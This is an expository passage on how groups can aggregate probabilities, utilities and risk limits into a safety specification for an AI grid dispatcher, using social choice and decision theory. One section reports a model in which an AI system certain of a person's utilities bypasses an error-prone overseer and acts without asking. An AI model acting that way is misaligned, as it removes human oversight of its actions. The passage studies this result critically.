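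Hylland and Zeckhauser proved that the problem is general in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making* (1979). They considered procedures that derive the group's probabilities only from its members' probabilities, and the group's utilities only from its members' utilities. If such a procedure adopts the members' beliefs when they all agree, and never chooses an option when every member prefers another, it must use one member's probabilities as the group's, whatever the others believe.

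*Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015) informally summarises a related theorem that Philippe Mongin proved in 1995. Suppose that the members and the group all maximise expected utility, each with their own probabilities. Under some technical conditions, a group that prefers whatever all its members prefer must copy either the probabilities or the utilities of a single member. If the group must also be indifferent whenever all its members are, and side with any member who has a preference when nobody else objects, no rule can meet all these requirements.

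Replacing exact probabilities with ranges doesn't remove the difficulty. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) shows that an impossibility can persist even when everyone accepts the same set of possible probabilities. For instance, both regions might agree that p lies between 10% and 90%, but each judge the deal by the end of the range that suits it. They would then vote for the dispatcher as before.

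Mongin concludes that unanimity has no force when people's reasons conflict, and calls such cases "spurious unanimity". In his example, everyone in a small country wants a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some hope it will sweep away the country's traditional way of life, while others want a little convenience and are sure the tradition will survive, so the bridge can't satisfy both groups.

People can also agree on a procedure because they hold conflicting beliefs. In an example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), supporters and opponents of an amendment both back a two-thirds rule because each side believes it has more than two-thirds of the voters. Similarly, the operator and the hospitals could agree on a voting rule for the grid because each believes it has enough votes to win.

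### Respecting only agreement that shares its probabilities

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, reply that the impossibility results rely on too strong a unanimity condition. They imagine two gentlemen who agree to a duel. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing at −5, and each is at least 85% sure that he will win. Both therefore expect to gain, although their utilities add up to −4 whoever wins. Gilboa and colleagues claim only that the men's agreement gives society no reason to favour the duel, not that society should stop it.

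They therefore require the group to respect unanimity only when all its members agree on the probabilities involved. More precisely, if everyone is indifferent between two such options, the group must be too. They prove that this condition holds exactly when the group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities and its probability for every event is a weighted sum of theirs:

P₀(E) = v₁P₁(E) + v₂P₂(E) + … + vₙPₙ(E), where the weights v add up to 1

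With equal weights, the two regions would give state one a probability of 50%, each expect to lose one unit, and reject the dispatcher. The theorem does not determine either set of weights. Without further conditions, it even allows one person to have all the weight.

A less demanding remedy tests the deal without changing anyone's probabilities. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, argue that trade based on different tastes is fine because tastes can't be wrong, but trade based on incompatible beliefs may mean that somebody is mistaken. Under their test, everyone must want the deal, and there must also be a single belief that, if everyone held it, would lead them all to expect a gain. The dispatcher fails because no value of p is good for both regions. If the unlucky region lost 0.5 units instead of 3, both regions would expect to gain at any p between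 one third and two thirds, so the deal would pass even if they still disagreed about p.

### Letting weight follow the better predictions

Disagreement about probabilities can also make a bet attractive. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) describes a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake is red, and Bob is 90% sure that it is green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. No robot that gives Alice and Bob fixed weights can offer that deal.

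Critch and Russell prove that an agreement between such parties is Pareto efficient only if the weights move with the evidence. At each step, the AI system chooses the action that maximises

w₁ × P₁(observations) × E₁[U₁] + w₂ × P₂(observations) × E₂[U₂]

P₁(observations) is the probability that party 1's original beliefs gave to everything the system has observed so far, given the system's actions. E₁[U₁] is party 1's expected utility under its updated beliefs. A party that predicted events well therefore gains influence. If both parties have the same beliefs, the two probabilities are always equal, so the weights stay fixed and the formula reduces to Harsanyi's.

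Suppose the hospitals put the yearly chance of a major blackout under C at 1 in 100, the operator puts it at 1 in 1,000, and they start with equal weights. After ten years without a blackout, the operator's share of the weight would be only about 52%. If a blackout happened in the first year, the hospitals' share would rise to 91%, and the system would probably move to a safer setting. For rare disasters, the weights would change very little until the harm had happened, and after an extinction nobody would be left to benefit from having predicted it.

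The arrangement also depends on the kind of agreement that Mongin distrusts. Giving away the whole cake yields 30 units in total, while splitting it yields 40. Alice gains from the bet only if the probability of red is above two thirds, and Bob gains only if it is below one third. No single probability satisfies both conditions, so the bet fails the no-betting test. In a safety specification, such an arrangement could harm people who made no predictions, because hospitals that overestimated the danger would lose influence and their patients would lose protection.

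Critch and Russell assume that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. They also warn that the parties must remain willing to keep the agreement after losing their bets. They are concerned with powers, such as two nations, that might otherwise race to build rival AI systems. If the parties could build a joint system only by accepting some bets, a deal based on conflicting forecasts could still be safer than the race.

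### Three ways to organise the decision

A region could pool probabilities first and preferences second, as the theorem of Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler suggests. This prevents false agreement, but averaging the probabilities can lose information. Mongin imagines an urn where, say, 10% of the balls are white and the rest are black. Two people each draw a ball, put it back and report how likely it is that they drew an even number of white balls between them. If both drew white, each thinks the other probably drew black and reports 10%. The average is also 10%, but anyone who understands their reasoning can infer from their answers that both drew white, so the number is certainly even. The two people could work this out too if they heard each other's answers. Experts should therefore exchange estimates and reasons before anyone averages the estimates, as Saeri and colleagues' 272 experts did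 over three rounds.

The kind of average used can also determine whether a setting passes. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, shows that a group that also wants to update its beliefs consistently as evidence arrives must combine probabilities geometrically, by multiplying them instead of adding them. If one engineer puts the chance of a blackout at 1 in 10 and another at 1 in 1,000, the ordinary average is about 5% and the equal-weight geometric one is about 1%. With a limit of 2%, the setting would fail under the ordinary average and pass under the geometric one. Geometric pooling also makes the group's estimate 0% if a single expert answers 0%, and it gives no result if another expert answers 100%. The 2023 survey of AI researchers included both answers.

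Another option is to let experts supply the probabilities and the public supply the preferences. This suits the conditional questions that distinguish Leila from Imran, because residents don't have to estimate anything. But whoever picks the experts may determine the outcome, and the experts' figures can contain value judgments. For example, Saeri and colleagues' scale put more than a million deaths and authoritarian "lock-in" in the same category of catastrophe, though they acknowledge the two may not be equally bad.

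Residents may also reject the experts' figures. Forecasting Research asked how likely it was that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median answer was 62% among experts and 35% among the public. A specification based on the experts' figure could seem needlessly strict to the public, even if it followed the public's preferences exactly.

Finally, a region could let people vote or bargain over whole settings without separating their beliefs from their preferences. Nobody then has to state a probability or defer to an expert, and a nurse who knows that the backup generators often fail can act on that knowledge. But this approach can produce false agreement, and its result soon goes out of date. If new storm data cut C's risk from 1 in 100 to 1 in 300, the region couldn't tell from the votes who had rejected C because they thought a blackout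 likely, so it would have to ask everyone again.

Combining expert estimates with the public's conditional answers looks like the best choice for the grid. The engineers have fault records, so their estimates fall within a fairly narrow range, and officials can look up how many residents would accept C at 1 in 300 without holding another vote. For extinction risk, experts' answers to the same question range from 0% to 70% or more, so the same method would give most of the power to whoever chose the experts.

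## Working with incomplete and uncertain answers

Officials who want to know how many residents would accept setting C at 1 in 300 will find gaps in the survey answers. Some residents never got the relevant question. Others aren't sure what they think, and a few believe that cheaper power and a lower risk of deaths can't be compared. Asking more questions will fill only some of these gaps.

### What a gap can mean

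If a resident has a firm view that the survey hasn't yet uncovered, analysts can represent their uncertainty about it as a probability distribution over utilities. They might start by treating every cost of a blackout between £5bn and £50bn as equally likely, then update the probabilities after each answer. Good questions bring the estimate closer to the resident's one true figure.

A resident who is unsure of her own view can give an interval instead of a number. Her uncertainty may also show up in her choices. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) models a "limit of discernibility" σ, the smallest difference in utility that a person can detect. A person picks option x over option y only if u(x) > u(y) + σ. Joan values setting C at 50 units and setting B at 39, a gap of 11, so if her limit were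 15 units she couldn't choose between them. An extra £5m of savings from C would widen the gap to 16, and she would pick C.

We need a set of utility functions to represent a resident who finds two options incomparable. She ranks one option above another only if every function gives it a higher score. Consider a nurse who sees the grid as Joan does when she thinks about her bills and as Imran does when she thinks about her patients. She ranks setting B above A because B scores higher from both points of view (39 to 9.9 from Joan's and 30 to 9 from Imran's). But she leaves B and C unranked, because C scores higher than B from Joan's point of view (50 to 39) and lower from Imran's (−40 to 30). If C saved an extra £5m, she would still leave them unranked, because C would have to save over £70m more to score higher from both points of view.

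If a survey forces the nurse to choose anyway, she may pick C one week and B the next, depending on which concern matters more to her that day. An analyst would mistake this for carelessness. Benavoli and colleagues point out that the comparisons developers use to train language models usually have this flaw, because people must pick one of two answers. A "can't compare" option would avoid this problem, though some people would choose it just to skip a hard question.

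The hospital manager who refuses any risk above 1 in 1,000 can easily compare options. Benavoli and colleagues represent preferences like hers with a lexicographic utility, which is a list of utilities in strict order of priority. Her first utility is 1 if a setting stays within the limit and 0 if it doesn't, and her second is the saving. Settings A and B tie on the first, so she chooses B for its larger saving.

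### Two formulas for risk attitude

To fill gaps from a few answers, analysts usually assume a formula for risk attitude and estimate its parameters. Economists often use constant relative risk aversion (CRRA), in which the utility of consuming an amount c is

u(c) = (c¹⁻ᵞ − 1) / (1 − γ), or log c if γ = 1

A higher γ means that each extra pound matters less to someone who is already well off. A coin toss between an income of £15,000 and one of £60,000 gives £37,500 on average. With γ = 2, the toss is only as good as a guaranteed £24,000, because ½ × (1/15,000 + 1/60,000) = 1/24,000. With γ = 1, it is as good as a guaranteed £30,000.

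The philosopher Lara Buchak puts caution into the treatment of probabilities instead. In her risk-weighted expected utility, the outcomes run from worst to best, and Pᵢ is the chance of doing at least as well as outcome i:

REU = u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃)(u₃ − u₂) + …

The function r expresses the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the person gives less weight to gains that might not happen. *Precis of Risk and Rationality* (Buchak, 2017) applies this to a choice between a secure job worth 4 units and a start-up. The start-up has a 20% chance of being worth 1, a 50% chance of 4, a 29% chance of 6 and a 1% chance of 7. Its expected utility is 4.01, so an expected utility maximiser joins it. With r(p) = p², its value is 1 + 0.8² × 3 + 0.3² × 2 + 0.01² × 1 = 3.10, so the cautious person takes the secure job.

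Buchak's formula can explain choices that expected utility theory cannot, whatever the shape of the utility curve. In a problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais, most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing, but most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. If getting nothing has a utility of 0 and $1 million has a utility of 1, expected utility theory requires the utility of $5 million to be below 1.1 for the first choice and above 1.1 for the second. Under Buchak's formula with r(p) = p², any utility between 1.21 and 2.99 for $5 million fits both choices.

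Armendt, in *On Risk and Rationality*, cites a theorem by Matthew Rabin as strong evidence that curved utility can't fully explain plausible levels of risk aversion. Rabin showed that if a person's utility curves enough to make her always refuse a coin toss to win $110 or lose $100, she would also refuse to risk $1,000 on a coin toss, however large the prize.

One reply is that a person's utilities can include her dislike of gambling. Clatterbuck and colleagues prefer to treat that dislike separately, because someone who dislikes an outcome and someone who dislikes taking chances may make the same choice for different reasons. For rare disasters, though, the grid's settings can't distinguish the two. With r(p) = p², a 1 in 1,000 chance of a blackout counts almost the same as a 2 in 1,000 chance, which has the same effect as doubling how bad the blackout is. To tell the two apart, an interviewer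 would also have to ask about larger probabilities, and assume that the resident's attitude toward risk is the same for small and large ones.

Buchak argues that a person can rationally give extra weight to bad outcomes. If so, a specification that corrected for Joan's overweighting of small probabilities would override her values.

### How much the curvature matters

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) shows how much a single parameter can change the acceptable risk. In its model, each year of AI use raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of human extinction. People should stop using the AI when a year of life becomes worth more than 10 times a year's consumption, because a 1% risk of losing everything then outweighs 10% growth. In the United States today, a year of life is worth about six times annual consumption.

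With γ = 1, the value of a year of life is 6 + log c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. It reaches 10 only when consumption has grown 55-fold, which takes 40 years and brings a total extinction risk of 33%. With γ = 2, the value is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has grown by 57%, after 4.5 years and with a total risk of 4%.

A second version of the model calculates the highest one-off risk of extinction that would be worth taking, shown in the last three columns below.

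| γ | Total risk at 1% a year | One-off risk for 10% growth | One-off risk for infinite consumption | One-off risk for 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1.01 for one-off risks) | 33% | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4% | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 2% | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is above 1, utility has an upper limit, so even infinite wealth adds little. But longer lives directly offset the risk of death.

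If a survey could establish only that the public's γ lies between 1 and 3, the acceptable risk in the first column could be anywhere from 2% to 33%. A modest difference in the preferences people reveal about money therefore makes a large difference to the limit. The limit also depends on whose γ is used. *The Economics of p(doom)* suggests that a value of 1 or less could represent a decision by a few people with exceptionally little aversion to risk.

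These percentages are illustrations rather than recommended limits. Jones made up the 1% yearly risk. If it were 2%, the best choice in the model would be not to use the AI at all, for any of the three values of γ. The model also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, and leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer.

### Minimax regret on the grid

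Owen, another resident, is sure only that avoiding a major blackout is worth between £5bn and £50bn to the region. We can use minimax regret to make a decision from that range without assuming that some figures in it are more likely than others.

Braziunas and Boutilier (2012), in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, define minimax regret in three steps. The regret of choosing x instead of y is the most that y's utility could exceed x's under any utility function that fits the person's answers. The maximum regret of x is its largest regret against any alternative. The rule then picks the option with the smallest maximum regret.

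The net value of each setting is its yearly saving minus the cost of a blackout multiplied by the probability of one. The figures are in £m a year.

| Setting | Value if a blackout costs £5bn | Value if it costs £50bn | Regret at £5bn | Regret at £50bn | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.5 | 5 | 25.5 | 0 | 25.5 |
| B | 35 | −10 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| C | 10 | −440 | 25 | 445 | 445 |

The rule chooses B, which is at most £15m a year worse than the best setting. Checking the two ends of the range is enough, because each setting's value falls in a straight line as the cost of a blackout rises. C is never the best choice for Owen, because B beats it whenever a blackout costs more than about £2.2bn.

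### Choosing the next question

A common strategy is to compare the current choice with the rival that causes its largest regret. *Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization* (2020) adapts this approach. For Owen, the current choice is B and its rival is A. Moving from B to A gives up £30m a year and lowers the chance of a blackout by 9 in 10,000, so the two are equally good if a blackout costs £30m ÷ 0.0009, or about £33.3bn. The interviewer should ask Owen whether avoiding a blackout is worth more than that. Across the rest of his range, A is best if he says yes and B is best if he says no, so either answer reduces his largest regret to zero.

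The interviewer could instead split the range in half and ask whether Owen puts the cost above £27.5bn. If he said yes, A would be the safer choice, but its regret could still be £5.25m a year, so the interviewer would need to ask another question.

Few people have an opinion about £33.3bn. For each of two million residents, the same question is whether they would give up £15 a year to cut the yearly chance of a major blackout from 10 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000. This just asks Owen to choose between A and B, which a survey could have done at the start. The method is much more useful when there are thousands of possible settings, too many for anyone to compare every pair.

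For such cases, Braziunas and Boutilier ask about a few features at a time, because people struggle to compare options that differ in more than five or six. They also ask yes-or-no questions about whether a value lies above some level. *Constraint-Based Optimization and Utility Elicitation Using the Minimax Decision Criterion* (Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, 2006) reports tests in which several regret-based methods needed few questions and ran fast enough for a live conversation.

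### Averages, regret and caution

A Bayesian analyst would average over Owen's possible values instead. If every cost from £5bn to £50bn is equally likely, the average is £27.5bn. Setting A is worth £7.25m a year at that cost, B £12.5m and C −£215m, so the analyst also chooses B. But if Owen's other answers suggested a 70% chance of £50bn and a 30% chance of £5bn, the average would be £36.5bn and the analyst would switch to A. The minimax regret choice would still be B, because that rule doesn't use probabilities.

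Minimax regret also depends heavily on where the range ends. If Owen's upper figure were £62bn instead of £50bn, the minimax regret option would be A, even if he thought anything above £50bn very unlikely.

Adding an option that nobody wants can also change the result. As University of Washington's *ProblemSet4 Risk Weighted Expected Utility* notes, minimax regret violates Chernoff's condition, under which removing rejected options never changes the choice. Suppose Owen's range ran to £65bn. The largest regrets would be £25.5m for A and £28.5m for B, so the rule would choose A. Now the operator adds a setting D, which saves £60m with a 1 in 250 chance of a blackout. At £5bn, D is worth £40m, which raises A's largest regret to £30.5m but leaves B's at £28.5m. The rule switches to B, although D's own largest regret, over £200m, is far too high for D to be chosen. An operator who wanted B could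 therefore add D to get it. Expected utility and Buchak's rule satisfy the condition, so neither has this weakness.

A cautious default is to choose the setting with the best worst case. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020) studies this goal alongside minimax regret, and the two can lead to different questions and decisions. Owen's worst case is a blackout costing £50bn, where A is worth £5m and B −£10m, so the cautious choice is A. If a blackout really costs £5bn, choosing A gives up £25.5m a year.

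Buchak defends caution when deciding for other people. According to Clatterbuck and colleagues, her principle is to assume "the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason" unless we know the person's own attitude. In her example, a carpool driver who finds the back seatbelts broken needs the passengers' permission to drive anyway, but not to fix the belts and arrive late. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that missing a gain can also be a harm. A client whose financial planner is too timid misses out on income they wanted a chance to earn, and treating this as less serious than a loss already assumes a strong aversion to risk.

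The phrase "within reason" is also open to interpretation. If £30bn were the highest reasonable cost of a blackout, B would be worth £10m in the worst case and A £7m, so the cautious choice would be B. Caution about Owen's values is also different from caution about what happens to the grid. *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (Easwaran, 2026) extends Buchak's formula so that the worst outcome can take absolute priority over all others. The worst outcome under every setting is a blackout, and if one happens, C will have saved £50m more than A. Such a rule would therefore lead to choosing C, the most dangerous setting.

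Caution is easier to justify for residents who never answered than for Owen, who can answer one more question. Minimax regret is a good way to choose that question, even if the region prefers to use averages for the final decision.

### When to stop asking

*RIGA* (2023) describes a search algorithm that asks questions as it searches and stops when the minimax regret drops below a set tolerance. With a tolerance of zero, it continues until it has found the person's best option. A region with a tolerance of £20m a year could accept B for Owen at once, while one with a tolerance of £10m would ask about the £33.3bn.

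A Bayesian analyst compares the cost of a question with how much the answer is likely to improve the decision. If all costs from £5bn to £50bn are equally likely, there is a 37% chance that A is really better than B, and in those cases it is better by an average of £7.5m a year. A reliable answer is therefore worth about £2.8m a year, which would easily pay for another survey if Owen's uncertainty were typical of the region.

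Both calculations assume that Owen answers correctly, but people change their minds most often when a choice is close. If he says "yes" by mistake, minimax regret rules out every cost below £33.3bn, including the true one, and can't restore it. A Bayesian analyst who expects him to be right 86% of the time would raise the probability that his figure is above £33.3bn from 37% to 78%, and switch to A. If he said "no" when asked again, the probability would return to 37% and the analyst would switch back to B. Interviewers should therefore repeat the question that decides the outcome, even when the regret has apparently reached zero.

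The nurse may never get below the tolerance. Once she says she can't compare B and C, a second answer would mostly reflect her mood, so the interviewer should stop asking and use a stated rule to make the choice.

### Does safe AI need incomplete preferences?

Benavoli and colleagues model an AI system that serves one person and can carry out a plan, drop it, or let the person decide. They prove that a system that is certain of the person's utilities will never leave the decision to someone who makes mistakes. Suppose the system is certain that a plan is worth 10 units, and the person correctly approves or rejects plans 86% of the time. Asking would yield 8.6 units on average instead of 10, so the system goes ahead without asking.

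The argument for incomplete preferences builds on this result. A rational person who must choose between incomparable options will sometimes reverse her choice, as the nurse does. This makes her look prone to mistakes, and a system certain of her utilities will avoid her supervision. If she can instead report that the options are incomparable, the system no longer has a reason to avoid it.

But uncertainty can give the system a reason to ask, even if it assumes complete preferences. Suppose it assigns a 60% chance to the plan being worth 10 units to the person and a 40% chance to it being worth −10. Acting alone yields 2 units on average. Asking yields 0.6 × 8.6 − 0.4 × 1.4 = 4.6, so the system asks, even though the person still makes mistakes. The paper's theorem allows for this case. Incomplete preferences also don't help if the person is mistake-prone and the system is certain of her utilities,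 because it still doesn't ask. In 1,000 simulations by Benavoli and colleagues, a system with a single best guess never deferred, while systems that represented their uncertainty sometimes did. The evidence for representing uncertainty is therefore much stronger than the evidence that safety requires incomplete preferences.

Incompleteness is also a practical problem. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that when options are incomparable, their system "remains undecided" and takes no action. A grid dispatcher can't do that, because the power stations are always running at some setting. If that setting were C, indecision would keep the region at the highest risk.

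A specification can get around this by recording the incomplete preference and naming a fallback. For the nurse, B could be at most 11 units worse than the best setting, while C could be up to 70 units worse, so minimax regret selects B. A cautious rule also selects B, because B has the best worst case across her two points of view. The region could use B on her behalf and record that she never ranked it above C.

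## Combining individual limits into one number

A gatekeeper needs a single limit to compare with each plan's risk, however many people contribute to setting it. Suppose seven residents each name the highest yearly chance of a major blackout they think the specification should allow. Their answers are 1 in a million, 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10,000 (twice), 1 in 1,000 (twice) and 1 in 100.

The region could use the arithmetic mean (the sum of the answers divided by seven), the geometric mean (the seventh root of their product), the median (the middle answer), or the strictest answer. The last two columns of the table show what happens if the resident who said 1 in 100 says 1 in 10 instead.

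| Rule | Limit | Settings that pass | Limit after the change | Settings that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1.7 in 1,000 | A and B | 1.5 in 100 | A, B and C |
| Geometric mean | 1.4 in 10,000 | A | 1.9 in 10,000 | A |
| Median | 1 in 10,000 | A | 1 in 10,000 | A |
| Strictest answer | 1 in a million | None | 1 in a million | None |

The arithmetic mean mostly reflects one resident, whose answer of 1 in 100 makes up 82% of the total. The other six all wanted a stricter limit than the mean. The mean also depends on how the limits are expressed. If the residents gave the same answers as "once in 100 years", "once in 1,000 years" and so on, the mean would be once in 160,000 years, about 280 times stricter. The median is 1 in 10,000 either way.

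The geometric mean treats every tenfold difference equally, so it works better for answers that range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100. But, as with the experts' estimates, a single answer of zero makes the result zero.

The strictest-answer rule has the same weakness, which gets worse as more people take part. If 1% of residents would answer zero, a random panel of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one of them. The rule can also increase risk. Here it rules out setting A, so the region would keep its human dispatchers. If their yearly risk of a major blackout is 1 in 2,000, as in the earlier example, the region would face five times the risk it would under A.

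### Why the median rewards honest answers

A rule is strategy-proof if no one can gain by misreporting their preferences. The arithmetic mean is far from strategy-proof. The resident who wants 1 in 100 could answer 1 in 15, which would raise the mean to almost exactly 1 in 100. If the other six responded by answering zero, the lowest possible answer, she could answer 7 in 100 and bring the mean back to 1 in 100. On a panel of up to 100 people, one such resident can always push the mean up to 1 in 100.

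*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem among people who rate a chatbot's answers. If one rater honestly gives 3 out of 10 and two others give 6, the mean is 5. The first rater can lower the mean to 4 by giving 0 instead, but the median stays at 6. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that training a language model on human feedback already merges conflicting judgments, though the rule for merging them is hidden in the training method.

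The median is strategy-proof if everyone's preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each person has a favourite limit and likes other limits less the further they are from it in either direction. Imran's preferences are single-peaked because he likes setting B best and likes both the safer A and the riskier C less.

*Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) proves that when the median is chosen, no resident can gain by misreporting her favourite limit. If a resident whose favourite is stricter than the median names an even stricter limit, the median doesn't move, because her answer was already on that side. If she names a laxer one, the median either stays the same or becomes laxer, which she likes less. The same reasoning applies in reverse to residents who want a laxer limit than the median, and the resident in the middle already has her favourite.

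The rule can also be seen as a menu, which is how *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) treats strategy-proof rules. Other people's answers determine which limits are on each person's menu, and an honest answer selects the one that person likes best. For the resident who wants 1 in a million, the other six answers leave a menu that runs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. She gets 1 in 10,000, and no other answer would get her a stricter limit.

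If preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, the median also beats every other limit in a head-to-head vote. In the earlier panel of 100 residents, the median choice, B, likewise wins both of its head-to-head votes.

These results assume that people name their favourite limit, which may be lower than the highest risk they would accept. Imran would rather have a £60m saving with a 5 in 1,000 chance of a blackout than no saving and no risk, but his favourite setting has a risk of only 1 in 1,000. The region should ask people which limit the specification should contain, and explain how much stricter limits would reduce the saving. If people were told the saving was the same at every level of risk, almost everyone's favourite would be zero risk.

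People also have to realise that lying can't get them a better limit. Bade and Gonczarowski (2016), in *Gibbard-Satterthwaite Success Stories and Obvious Strategyproofness*, prove that the median is not "obviously" strategy-proof. An honest resident may still get a limit she hates, while one who lies may get her favourite if everyone else happens to name it. She has to compare the cases one by one to see that lying never helps. The strictest-answer rule is easier to trust because an official could raise the limit step by step from zero until someone says stop, and each resident would only have to wait until it reached her favourite.

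*Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems* (Puppe and Rollmann, 2021) reports an experiment in which 120 people voted in groups of five on how to divide money among three projects. When groups used the mean, participants often voted for extremes if the best strategy was easy to spot. None of the 288 results under the mean matched what honest votes would have produced, compared with 39 of 288 under a rule based on medians. The median-based rule was not fully strategy-proof, because the medians had to be rescaled to fit the budget, but many participants misreported even when honesty would have served them just as well. A region that uses the median should therefore explain why exaggerating is pointless, preferably with a practice round.

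### Adding fixed votes for caution

In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin identified every rule for single-peaked preferences that is strategy-proof, treats everyone alike and always gives a Pareto efficient result. A limit is Pareto efficient if no other limit would be better for someone and worse for no one. Moulin proved that each of these rules takes the median of the n people's answers and n − 1 fixed votes:

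limit = median(x₁, …, xₙ, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

The region chooses the fixed votes, a₁ to aₙ₋₁, before anyone answers. With seven residents there are six fixed votes, and their positions determine how cautious the rule is.

| Fixed votes | What the rule does | Limit for the seven answers |
|---|---|---|
| Three at 0, three at 100% | Takes the ordinary median | 1 in 10,000 |
| Five at 0, one at 100% | Takes the second-strictest answer | 1 in 100,000 |
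| Six at 0 | Takes the strictest answer | 1 in a million |
| Six at 1 in 2,000 | Keeps the present risk unless all seven want a stricter limit or all seven want a laxer one | 1 in 2,000 |

The second-strictest answer is a reasonable choice for a cautious region, because it takes at least two people to force the limit down to zero.

If the region gives up Pareto efficiency, it can use n + 1 fixed votes to cap the result. With four fixed votes at zero and four at 1 in 1,000, the result is the residents' median or 1 in 1,000, whichever is lower. Even if all seven residents wanted 1 in 100, they would get 1 in 1,000. That is inefficient for the seven, but it could protect people who have no vote, such as neighbours across the border.

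The region should consider the scale before spacing the fixed votes evenly. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) studies a rule that spaces them evenly so that the result follows the mean more closely. On a scale from 0 to 1, the lowest of six evenly spaced votes would be 1 in 7. All seven residents gave lower answers, so the rule would select the laxest of their answers, 1 in 100. Rules that always take the same place in the order, such as the median or the second-strictest answer, avoid this problem. Jennings and colleagues prove that these are the only strategy-proof rules that treat people alike, respond to their answers and are unaffected by any change of scale, such as from probabilities to logarithms.

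### Several limits at once

A region might want separate limits for blackouts caused by equipment failures, storms and sabotage. It can take the median for each cause if residents' preferences are separable, meaning the limit they want for one cause doesn't depend on the limits for the others. Border and Jordan (1981) proved in *Straightforward Elections, Unanimity, and Phantom Voters* that with such preferences, every strategy-proof rule that respects unanimous choices sets each limit separately.

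But residents who care about the total risk will want a stricter limit on sabotage if the limit on storms is lax. Suppose there are three causes, and three residents each want a total of 2 in 10,000, split equally between two causes with zero for the third. If each resident chooses a different cause for the zero, the median for every cause is 1 in 10,000, and the medians add up to 3 in 10,000, more than anyone wanted. (Puppe and Rollmann give the same example for budgets, where the medians add up to more money than there is.) A resident who expects this has a reason to name a lower limit than she wants.

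A more sophisticated rule would not solve the problem. Border and Jordan showed that if people's preferences for different limits can interact even slightly, the only strategy-proof rule that respects unanimity is dictatorship, where one person's favourite always wins. If residents care mainly about the total, the region could ask them only for that and let engineers divide it among the causes as cheaply as possible.

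### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

The same difficulty affects voting in general. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Mark Satterthwaite, in 1975, independently proved that every strategy-proof voting rule is a dictatorship if at least three outcomes can win, people may rank them in any order, and chance plays no part (the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem).

People can also gain by voting dishonestly under the median rule when preferences are not single-peaked. Suppose a resident would buy a home battery under settings B and C, so that a blackout would no longer bother her. She likes A best, because she wouldn't need the battery, and C second, because it saves more than B. If one neighbour votes for B and another for C, the median is B when she votes honestly for A. If she votes for C instead, the median is C, which she prefers.

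The theorem does not mean that people will manipulate every vote. They often don't know how others will vote, which makes it harder to find a lie that would help them, although Conitzer and colleagues warn against relying on this. The theorem also doesn't apply to votes between only two options, so the South Korean participants had no reason to misreport their preferences in their final vote.

### Paying for influence

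Payments offer another way around the theorem. In a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, each party states how much money each option is worth to it. The option with the highest total wins, and each party pays for the loss that its participation causes the others. The simplest case is an auction where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. On the grid, the mechanism could work like this:

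B is worth £20m more than A to the operator and £10m more to households, while A is worth £25m more than B to hospitals. B wins by £30m to £25m. The operator and households each pay the amount by which A would have won without them, which is £15m for the operator and £5m for households.

Exaggerating doesn't pay. If the hospitals claimed £40m, A would win, but they would have to pay £30m for something worth £25m to them.

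Many people would object to using this mechanism for safety. It measures how much people care by how much they would pay, so a rich operator can outweigh poor households that have more to lose. If the hospitals' claim had decided the result, they would have had to pay to protect patients from a risk that the operator created. A hospital manager who refuses any risk above 1 in 1,000 may have no price to give.

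The payments also can't simply go to the people at risk. If the hospitals received the £20m in the example, they could raise their claim to £29m and collect £28m. And groups can cheat together. If the operator and the households each claimed £30m, B would win and neither would pay anything. The mechanism is therefore better suited to sharing costs among companies than to deciding how much danger the public should face.

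### Strong objections and exposed people

The median is hard to manipulate because it doesn't change when an answer moves further from the middle. For the same reason, it doesn't reflect how strongly people object. If the resident who said 1 in a million is on a home ventilator and changes her answer to zero, the limit stays at 1 in 10,000. The answer of a household that would save an extra £10 a year under C also counts as much as that of a patient whose yearly risk of death would rise from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 2,000.

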